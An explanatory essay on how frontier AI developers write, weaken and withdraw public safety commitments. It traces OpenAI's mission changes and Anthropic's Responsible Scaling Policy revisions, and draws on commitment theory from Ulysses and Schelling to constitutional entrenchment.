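# How AI developers can write commitments that are hard to abandon

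## What a founding commitment is and how one gets dropped

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made public promises about what they will do as their models grow more powerful, such as stop competing with a safer rival, hold back a dangerous model, publish test results, or let outsiders check their work. They made many of these promises early, when they were easy to keep, and have since changed or dropped some of them. Leading AI companies have quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to an outside review that Iowa Public Radio reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

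A commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do something. A founding commitment is one that a company makes early on, before it has faced hard cases, and presents as a reason to trust it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a well-known founding commitment in its 2018 Charter. The company worried about a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI later cited this clause in its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure it said would align its incentives with a good outcome.

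Goals, forecasts and recommendations often look like commitments. A company tries to reach a goal and may miss it, a forecast is what it expects to happen, and a recommendation is what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. All of them appear, alongside real commitments, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current rulebook of the company behind the Claude models:

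- Goals: Anthropic keeps a roadmap of planned safety improvements and describes its contents as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments.
- Forecasts: Anthropic expects to keep its models from helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons, but adds that it cannot make guarantees while attackers keep adapting.
- Recommendations: a separate column lists what every frontier developer should be able to show once its models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic uses the list as a guide and declines to bind itself to it alone.
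- Commitments: Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

A sentence that says a company "will" do something is not always a commitment. Anthropic writes that it "will work toward a practice" of having outsiders review its risk reports, but nobody could ever show that it had failed to work toward this. It does commit to at least one full outside review whenever a report covers models above a stated capability level and the public version omits important information. A workable test for a commitment is whether someone with full access to the company's records could tell, on a given day, if the company had done what it said.

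A promise with a condition attached can pass this test too. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, describes "if-then commitments", in which a specified dangerous capability in a model triggers a requirement for certain protections, and the company delays its work until they are in place. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies have promised, recommends a variant for steps that are costly and useless for one company to take alone. The company promises to act once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and it explains what would count as assurance.

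### Training runs, weights, evaluations and frameworks

A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, often over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes the main stage, pretraining, as the most expensive and time-consuming part, in which the model acquires its basic abilities. Engineers usually measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A promise about training runs applies before the model exists, and so earlier than a promise about releasing it.

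The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the Carnegie primer, anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, can undo that training. Many safety promises therefore cover the security of weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has published guidelines that grade security by the kind of attacker it would stop, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on them.

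A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The ideal test for weapons advice would measure whether novices with basic equipment built a weapon more often when they had the model. Nobody can run that test, so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as hard biology questions, reasoning that a model that fails these is far from being able to do the dangerous task. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that such tests can underestimate a model if testers prompt it badly, or overestimate it if it has memorised similar questions. Some companies therefore act when results come near the danger level, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

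A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own.

### Where developers put their promises

A developer can publish the same sentence in several kinds of document. The choice of document affects who can change the sentence later and who, if anyone, can sue over it.

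| Document | Who can change it | Who can go to court over it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Directors or managers, in the next filing or web edit | For a charity, the tax authority can review its exemption and a state attorney general can act; the public cannot |
| Charter, in the sense of a page of principles | The company, at any time | No one, on the strength of the page alone |
| Certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document on file with a state | Directors and shareholders, by vote; a larger majority if the certificate demands one | Shareholders, within limits |
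| Safety framework | Usually executives and the board | No one under the framework itself; a state, where a statute obliges the company to follow it |
| Contract | The parties, together | Either party; an outsider only if the contract gives that right |
| Government pledge | The company, by withdrawing | As a rule no one, if the pledge is voluntary |
| Executive's essay | The executive, by writing another | No one over the promise itself; investors, if a misleading statement cost them money |

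Regulators and investors can sometimes challenge a false public statement in any of these documents under consumer-protection or securities law. Those claims depend on showing deception, and an honest change of mind is usually not deceptive.

Mission statements have a little legal weight. An American non-profit must describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and describes rewrites in five of those years, while *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) counts six. The 2016 text included helping the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022. In the 2024 return, it cut the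 statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return. That sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI may partly have been making the two documents consistent. Even so, the shorter text gives officials much less to hold the organisation to.

To a corporate lawyer, a company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state where it incorporates. OpenAI's Charter is a web page, not a charter in this sense. Anthropic, for example, is incorporated in Delaware, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A certificate is harder to change than a web page, but how much harder depends on who controls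 the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, TheZvi concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the board.

Safety frameworks change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto at that step. Anthropic must publish each new version and a log of the differences by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning of a change. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Anthropic addresses that requirement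 in separate documents.

A pledge to a government can be strongly worded without giving anyone the right to sue. In a pledge made around the 2024 Seoul AI summit, sixteen companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The White House also obtained voluntary promises in 2023 and 2026. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from such pledges at any time and for any reason, with few immediate consequences. He does think the pledges can matter in court indirectly. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that spreads through voluntary pledges can become the standard that courts apply. But this helps only people who have already been harmed.

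An executive's essay is the least binding vehicle for a commitment. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by the sceptical commentator Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. Tech Trenches still believes the company did postpone something. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus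 in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors could also sue over a misleading statement in the essay, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, but the essay gives nobody a right to enforce the delay.

### Five ways a commitment lapses

The plainest way to drop a commitment is to rewrite it. A developer's website might promise an outside safety test before every release, and a year later promise outside tests "where appropriate". In 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it removed that promise, citing competition and geopolitics. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause in a rewrite. A company can instead leave the old text in place and publish a newer document that omits the promise. OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles left out the Charter's promise to step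 aside, as Euronews (2026) reported.

A term's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, a developer might promise to announce every "major" security breach. If someone then copies part of its training code, the safety officer might decide that a breach is major only if it affects customers' data. This is harder for outsiders to notice than a rewrite because they have no two versions to compare. The risk exists whenever a rule's author also interprets it, and at Anthropic the safety officer's duties include judgement calls on what the policy means. That policy imposes extra duties if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress. In July 2026 the company addressed a question people had asked about whether this threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same. Anthropic decided that it would not, and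 recorded the answer in the policy and the change log rather than in a private memo.

Many commitments lapse through an exception written into them from the start. A developer might promise to run a month of tests before each release unless a rival has already released a comparable model. If a rival does so, the developer could cut the tests to three days. The Carnegie Endowment primer defends such escape clauses for early voluntary commitments, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the clause takes effect under competitive pressure, which is when outsiders most want the promise kept. Anthropic's version has a narrower exception. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has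 a significant lead.

Sometimes nobody performs the duty at all. For example, a developer might announce that it will fund an independent safety laboratory without setting a sum or a date, and then never budget the money. Three years later, the announcement is still on its website. Because there was no deadline to miss, journalists have no specific event to report. AI Lab Watch asks companies to announce what they will do and also to show that they are doing it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers check only procedure, not whether the results were safe.

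Finally, the developer that made the promise may change its form or its owner. Say a non-profit laboratory promises to share its safety research, then moves its staff and models into a new commercial company. The promise still applies to the non-profit, but it has no research left to share. A sale can have the same effect, since a buyer that acquires only the models and chips is not automatically bound by the seller's public statements.

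A company that rewrites a commitment, reinterprets it or invokes an exception can claim, often truthfully, that it never broke its word. That makes these routes attractive and the public record a poor guide to how often promises fail. Some changes are sensible. Evaluations are a young science, and according to the Carnegie primer, many of today's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A company that could never revise a mistaken promise would make few promises. But in nearly all these cases, the people who decide whether a change is justified are the ones the promise was supposed to restrain.

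### The weakest version of a promise

Larkfield is a fictional frontier developer. Its founders fear that criminals or a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a very capable model, so they post one sentence on the company's website: "We intend to secure our models before scaling." Larkfield can get out of this commitment in any of the five ways.

- Rewriting: the chief executive can edit the page in an afternoon, without a vote, a notice or an archive of the old text.
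- Reinterpretation: "secure" could mean better passwords or defences that would hold against a state. "Scaling" could mean a larger training run or more customers. "Our models" might leave out a model still in training, whose weights are already worth stealing.
- Exception: Larkfield wrote no exceptions, but "intend" does the work of one. If a rival starts a larger run, Larkfield can explain that it did intend to wait, until circumstances changed.
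- Non-performance: the sentence has no date, no size of run and no security standard. Larkfield can train ever larger models while the security work stays in next year's plan, and on no particular day has it broken its promise.
- Restructuring or sale: if Larkfield moves its weights and chips to a subsidiary or sells them, the new owner never intended anything.

Strictly, Larkfield has stated a goal. Changing "intend to" to "will" would make it a commitment and remove the company's easiest excuse for dropping it. Other excuses would remain, because a reader could not tell how much security is enough, which training run counts, who decides, who may edit the page, or whether a buyer would have to honour it.

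## The theory of binding oneself, from Ulysses to constitutions to companies

Larkfield's founders expect that one day they will want to train a model before they have secured it, and they would like to stop themselves in advance. Philosophers and economists who study this problem often start with a scene from Homer's *Odyssey*.

### Ulysses at the mast

Ulysses, the Roman name for Odysseus, has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. In the translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts, the enchantress Circe tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him to the mast, and if he begs for release, they should "bind thee with yet more bonds". He does beg, straining at the ropes and signaling with his eyebrows, according to the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, but the crew tighten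 the ropes, as ordered, until the ship is out of range.

In a Ulysses contract, people restrict their own later choices because they do not trust themselves to choose well then. The Roman philosopher Seneca gives an ordinary example of people who cannot hold their drink and tell their servants to take them away from the party.

The plan worked for four reasons. Circe had told Ulysses what the temptation would be and where he would meet it. The rope was stronger than he was. The crew would not obey new orders, and the wax kept them from hearing the song that made him give them. The crew also knew when to untie him, and he would have starved if they had not.

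A company, like Ulysses, can usually foresee the temptation and write a commitment to resist it. It is harder to find people who will enforce the commitment and to decide when it should end. Ulysses's crew could not hear the Sirens, but the people who might refuse a chief executive's new orders are mostly employees, and if they own shares, they face the same temptation as the chief executive. Ulysses's ship also passed the Sirens quickly, whereas a race between AI developers may never reach a point at which the temptation has passed.

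The rope also let Ulysses risk listening to the Sirens, who offered him knowledge. Dickinson College Commentaries point out that Circe's advice let him experience their power without suffering the consequences. Similarly, outsiders might accept riskier research from a developer they trust to stop.

### Giving up options on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in people who bind themselves to influence someone else. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him but hopes to pay only $16,000. Refusing to pay more won't work, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The seller can see that the bet has changed the buyer's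 incentives, so the buyer's refusal to pay more is no longer a bluff.

Schelling then shows that the seller can defeat the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it. The third person has good reason to accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000 or does not sell at all. The bet has only shifted the negotiation from the buyer to him. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it costs too much to deal with them all, or using a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. The buyer could also send an agent who has no authority to pay more and represents directors who cannot meet again for months. Time locks on bank vaults work the same way, since a robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the door.

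Often the only thing people can pledge is their reputation. Schelling points out that this works only if the public can see both the promise and what happened afterwards, so a developer that trains its models in secret has not really pledged anything. He also describes how an opponent can undo a commitment by showing that a key word, such as "productivity", is ambiguous, so that nobody can tell whether the committed party has complied. People who want to back down can do the same to their own commitments by finding a persuasive reinterpretation of what they promised.

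### A promise that is best to make and best to break

Binding oneself can be useful even without weak will or hard bargaining. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government with good intentions, stable aims and full information can still do better by giving up its freedom to choose, because the best policy to announce today may not be the best policy to carry out later. The committee that awarded them the Nobel Prize (2004) calls this the time consistency problem.

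Kydland and Prescott use a flood plain as an example. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, and the government may announce that it will not build dams for anyone who does. But once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

Patents are another of their examples, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a new drug would cost an inventor $60 million to develop. With a patent, she would earn $80 million from selling it, and patients would gain $70 million after paying her price. If the government cancelled the patent once the drug existed, competitors would sell it at cost. She would earn nothing, and patients would gain $180 million, because they would pay less and more of them could afford it.

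| Outcome, in millions of dollars | Inventor | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise of a patent | +20 | +70 | +90 |
| Government cancels the patent after the invention | −60 | +180 | +120 |
| Inventor never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the invention, the government should promise a patent, since a gain of $90 million is better than nothing. Afterwards, the inventor has already spent the research money, and cancelling the patent raises the total gain by $30 million, so a government that cares only about the total would cancel it. The inventor can work this out too, so if the government stays free to do what is best at each moment, she never starts and society never gets the drug.

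In Kydland and Prescott's notation, people's early decision x₁ depends on the later policy π₂ that they expect. A government that fixes π₂ in advance counts both the policy's direct effects and its effect on x₁. A government that waits also considers the whole future, but it takes x₁ as given because people have already made that decision, so the term ∂x₁/∂π₂ drops out of its calculation. The two governments choose the same policy only if that term is zero or if a change in x₁ would not affect welfare. *Time Consistency*, a post on the blog Money and Banking, finds the same problem in bank regulation and tax policy.

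A safety promise has similar timing. The benefits come early, when researchers join the company, customers sign contracts and legislators decide that regulation can wait. The sacrifice comes later, when a rival is ahead and the next model is ready to train. By then the researchers have joined, and managers may drop the promise in good conscience because they estimate that dropping it does the most good from that day on. But if recruits and legislators expect this, the promise gains the company nothing.

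### Hostages

One remedy is to ensure that whoever makes a promise will lose something by breaking it. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, explains this with a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Suppose the second player gets 10 if the first does not trust him, 50 if he honours her trust and 70 if he abuses it. He would abuse it, so she does not trust him, and he gets 10. Now suppose he first posts a hostage, which can be anything he values and will lose if he abuses her trust. If it is worth more than 20 to him, the difference between 70 and 50, he will honour her trust. She can see this, so she trusts him, and he gets 50.

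A good reputation can have the same effect when people deal with each other repeatedly. But Raub notes that it may fail when someone has a "golden opportunity", a chance attractive enough to be worth losing future trust. A developer that believed its next model would settle the race might see that model as such an opportunity.

People who post a hostage may also get better terms in return. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, considers a supplier that can make a product cheaply only if it first buys equipment that is useless for anything else. The buyer can still cancel the order. To illustrate his model, suppose the equipment costs $10 and the product then costs $20 to make. The product will turn out to be worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely.

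If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge about $35.50 to break even, because it will sometimes buy the equipment and then lose the order. If the buyer agrees to pay the supplier $10 for cancelling, the price falls to $30. The buyer goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than $20, which is exactly when it is worth making. After cancellation payments, the buyer's average gain rises from about $20.80 to $22.

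But a supplier that profits from a cancellation may try to provoke one, or claim the payment on a technicality. Williamson illustrates the danger with a king who loves two daughters equally and must hand one over as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will have less reason to find an excuse to keep her. It is safer to pledge something that the giver values and the holder does not. But such a pledge does not compensate anyone for a broken promise.

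The holder must also be willing to take the hostage when the time comes. An unsigned note on Williamson's original article, *Williamson (1983)* (2016), dismisses his argument on the grounds that the holder will do whatever suits it at that point, regardless of what the parties intended. The objection is too sweeping, because a supplier that is owed money usually wants to collect it, but it is a fair warning about a holder with something to lose, such as a trustee who would have to ruin the company that pays his fees.

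### Constitutions and the people they bind

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard example. In his book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he argued that people who know they will act irrationally can still be rational indirectly, by arranging matters now so that their later weakness does less harm. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he described how people protect themselves from their passions, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing about it.

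Many writers have described constitutions as Ulysses contracts on a national scale. A people that knows it will sometimes choose unwisely forbids itself to make certain decisions. Elster quotes Spinoza, who made the comparison in the seventeenth century. Spinoza wrote that the ancient Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even the kings could not repeal established laws.

Elster was once attracted to the comparison between Ulysses and constitution-makers, but he came to think it was mostly wrong. The historian Jens Arup Seip had remarked that in politics people try only to bind others, not themselves. A majority that writes a constitution may be trying to restrain its opponents, or whoever wins the next election. Even founders who sincerely want to restrain themselves also restrain later generations, who never asked to be bound.

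It is also unclear what makes a constitution binding, since it is a text and the people it restrains include those who command the army. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, calls this the "positive puzzle" of constitutional commitment. One answer is that even an autocrat needs supporters, who will rely on his promises only if he would suffer for breaking them.

Company founders who adopt a rule are in a similar position. They bind themselves if they are still in charge when the temptation to break it comes. Otherwise they bind later managers, who took the job with the rule in place, and later investors, who bought their shares with the rule on file. Binding these people is easier to justify than binding people born under a constitution, because they had a choice, and investors who dislike the rule can offer less for the shares. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis at York University in Canada,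 goes further and argues that a commitment can be real without being self-imposed. On that view, the founders' rule would be a commitment even for managers who had no part in writing it.

Founders can also bind everyone except themselves by keeping enough votes to amend the rule. Anthropic's founders and employees may be in this position, if TheZvi is right that together they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

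### Entrenchment and its critics

An entrenched rule is harder to change than ordinary rules. Constitutions entrench rules in several ways. Some require a supermajority, a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress normally has to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it. Others impose a delay, for example by requiring a second vote after an election, so that a temporary majority has to win twice. The strictest method is an unamendable clause, which protects a principle or institution from the normal amendment process. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) treats these methods as points on a scale from provisional to permanent.

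One objection to entrenchment is that if a government's authority rests on the consent of its people, the living shouldn't have to obey an agreement that the dead made deliberately hard to change. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes answers that an inherited constitution protects the procedures through which later generations deliberate, according to a reader's notes on adambrown.info. A majority that could cancel elections or silence its critics might soon leave its successors with no way to govern themselves. Settled rules on voting and speech let later generations debate other questions.

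In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that entrenched rights prevent a legislature from doing its normal work of revising the law, and put judges in its place. He also rejects the comparison with Ulysses, who is under a spell when he begs for release and would disown his pleas an hour later. People who want to change a constitution have often thought carefully about what liberty or equality requires and reached a different conclusion from the founders, so binding them means taking one side in an honest disagreement.

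Waldron's objection also applies to companies. Suppose a later chief executive of Larkfield concludes that the founders chose the wrong security standard. She may be giving in to commercial pressure, or she may have learned something. Outsiders may be unable to tell which, and a binding commitment restrains her equally in both cases.

Courts and scholars are also hostile to ordinary laws that entrench themselves. In the United States, a legislature may not pass a statute that nobody can repeal, because one government is not supposed to bind the next. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) argues that this hostility is inconsistent, because politicians get the same results by other means, which the law mostly ignores. For example, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to make Social Security, the American public pension, politically impossible to repeal. He gave it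 no special legal protection, but the programme created supporters who have defended it ever since. In 2011, Republican legislators in Wisconsin weakened public-sector unions, which generally help Democrats win elections, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, to distinguish it from formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules about voting and amendment. They also doubt there is a good reason to praise entrenchment in a constitution but condemn it in a statute.

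A company can entrench a promise formally by requiring a large majority of shareholders to approve any change to it. It can also entrench the promise functionally by hiring a big security team, or by signing customers who choose the company because of the promise, so that many people will object if managers drop it. But functional entrenchment can also work against a promise. A company that has agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips will find it very hard to postpone its next training run, even if its safety policy requires a delay.

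### Four questions for a company

Anyone who wants to know whether a company has really bound itself can ask which temptation the promise guards against, whom it binds, who enforces it, and when they may lift it.

| | Temptation | Whom it binds | Who holds the rope | When they may untie it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Steering towards the Sirens | Ulysses | A crew that cannot hear the song | Once the ship is out of range |
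| Schelling's house buyer | Paying more than $16,000 | The buyer | The other party to the bet | Whenever that party agrees |
| A constitution | Overriding a protected right or institution | The founders, but mostly later generations | Courts, and citizens who would resist | After a successful amendment, if the clause allows one |
| Larkfield's web page | Unclear | Whoever runs Larkfield, in theory | Larkfield's chief executive | At any time |

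Different temptations call for different commitment devices. A delay works well against panic or excitement, which pass. A hostage works better against time inconsistency, because the promise will still be worth breaking next month. If managers have sincerely changed their minds, neither device helps determine whether they are right. Larkfield's founders mainly fear that they will start a large training run on badly protected computers because a rival has announced a bigger model. That pressure could last for years, so a short cooling-off period would not be enough.

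The promise on Larkfield's web page is weakest where it matters most, in binding the founders' successors. Unlike the founders, they cannot restrain themselves by remembering why the promise was made. A useful rule would have to bind future chief executives and directors, and any subsidiary or buyer that ends up with the chips. The usual legal tools for this are special classes of share, trusts and contracts.

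Whoever enforces a commitment should gain nothing from releasing the company from it or from falsely declaring a breach. Employees with shares would gain from a release, and a rival would profit from a false breach that stopped Larkfield's training run. Anthropic's delay of its next model has a simpler problem because, as Tech Trenches objected, only Anthropic decides when it is satisfied, so the company enforces its own commitment.

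The crew untied Ulysses once the danger had passed, and a company's rule can end the same way. Larkfield could lift the restriction once its weights are secure enough, rather than on a date set in advance. But somebody then has to judge whether the weights are secure enough, so this approach is only as good as the choice of who decides.

### When the rule turns out to be wrong

Persia's unchangeable laws could bind a king to a decree he regretted. In the biblical story that Spinoza cites, officials who want to trap Daniel, whom King Darius values, persuade the king to decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or man except him will be thrown to the lions. When Daniel is caught praying, Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, but he cannot change the law, and he sends Daniel to the lions' den. Daniel survives only by a miracle.

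An AI developer could also bind itself to a bad rule. The security standard it names might miss a new method of theft, leading the company to spend money on the wrong defences. Or the rule might forbid a training run that would have produced a better tool for detecting intruders. Williamson argues that complex contracts are always incomplete, because the parties fail to foresee some events and misjudge how to respond to others. Things can also go wrong through bad luck. In Raub's account of hostages, this can happen even when someone honours the other's trust, for example when an employee who meant to stay falls ill.

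A sunset date, on which the rule expires unless the company renews it, limits how long a mistake can last. But if the date falls in the middle of a race, managers can drop the rule by letting it expire, without having to break or amend it. Nor does a sunset date help anyone the rule harms before then, as when Daniel was thrown to the lions under a decree of Darius that was to last only thirty days.

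A company can also require a delay of, say, six months before any change to its rule takes effect. This stops managers from abandoning the rule during a bad week and gives employees, journalists and officials time to object. The delay does almost no harm if the rule is good, but a bad rule stays in force for six more months, which could be dangerous if it blocks an urgent fix. And if pressure from rivals lasts for years, managers can give notice, wait and then drop the rule anyway.

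Or the company can let an outsider approve exceptions. An outsider can examine the reasons for a change and tell a correction from an excuse, which a date or a delay can't do. Williamson recommends knowledgeable third parties, such as arbitrators, to fill gaps in contracts, and Albert would give citizens the power to change constitutional clauses that are otherwise unamendable.

But outsiders have their own weaknesses. The company knows more than they do about its models and may pay their fees, and Schelling's example of the seller shows how cheaply a third party can sometimes be persuaded to release someone from a commitment. Even an incorruptible outsider may hold the company to a commitment for too long if the public would blame her for a disaster and nobody would thank her for approving a sensible change.

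## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it was withdrawn

Anthropic did not need outside approval to withdraw the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It widened the exceptions in 2024 and dropped the promise in February 2026.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model at that level would need. Anthropic wrote that the scheme committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build more powerful ones outran its ability to put the required safeguards in place. The sentence was in bold on the second page, according to an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the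 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi.

The exception was narrow, and a rival having a better product would not have met its conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes it from the original text. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor.

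### A wider exception

Anthropic replaced this text with version 2.0 in October 2024. It had reviewed its first year under the policy and found lapses, which its change log still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show the policy's safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up before a model became dangerous. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

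Anthropic treated its policy as a rule when it reported being three days late, but it dealt with both lapses by relaxing the rule. It allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and it dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but both changes made the policy easier to keep.

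The new competitor clause mattered more. If another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the risk the other developer had already created. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards in response to an ordinary competitor, without a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe.

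Despite the clause, Anthropic kept describing the policy in strong terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. That version also narrowed a security standard and was the last to contain the promise to pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

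Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it moved much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone into the recommendations.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy them, unless the competitor clause applies | No general promise; Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its rivals |
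| Chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards at ASL-3, the level already in force | The same safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a later safety level | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold; the written case becomes a recommendation |
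| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company |

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, the strict rule applied under the old policy but does not under the new one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment that depends on competitors applies.

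One of those commitments is to delay when Anthropic is well ahead. The other is to delay if the company has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will hold back its own models until its protections are at least as good. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any single rival that has a better safeguard at a similar cost, but does not commit to delaying its models to do so.

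Risk Reports are the main replacement for the promise to pause. Each one must assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the safety officer normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report as well.

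Anthropic kept other parts of the policy, including its safety officer, its channels for staff to report violations, and the yearly outside review of procedure.

The company then revised the new text four times in five months. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also reduced the group of employees entitled to a completely unredacted copy from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not list, which is too vague to count as a commitment.

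The roadmap has produced some results. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the target and the date in advance, so outsiders would have noticed if it had missed.

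### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. It wrote in version 3.0 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

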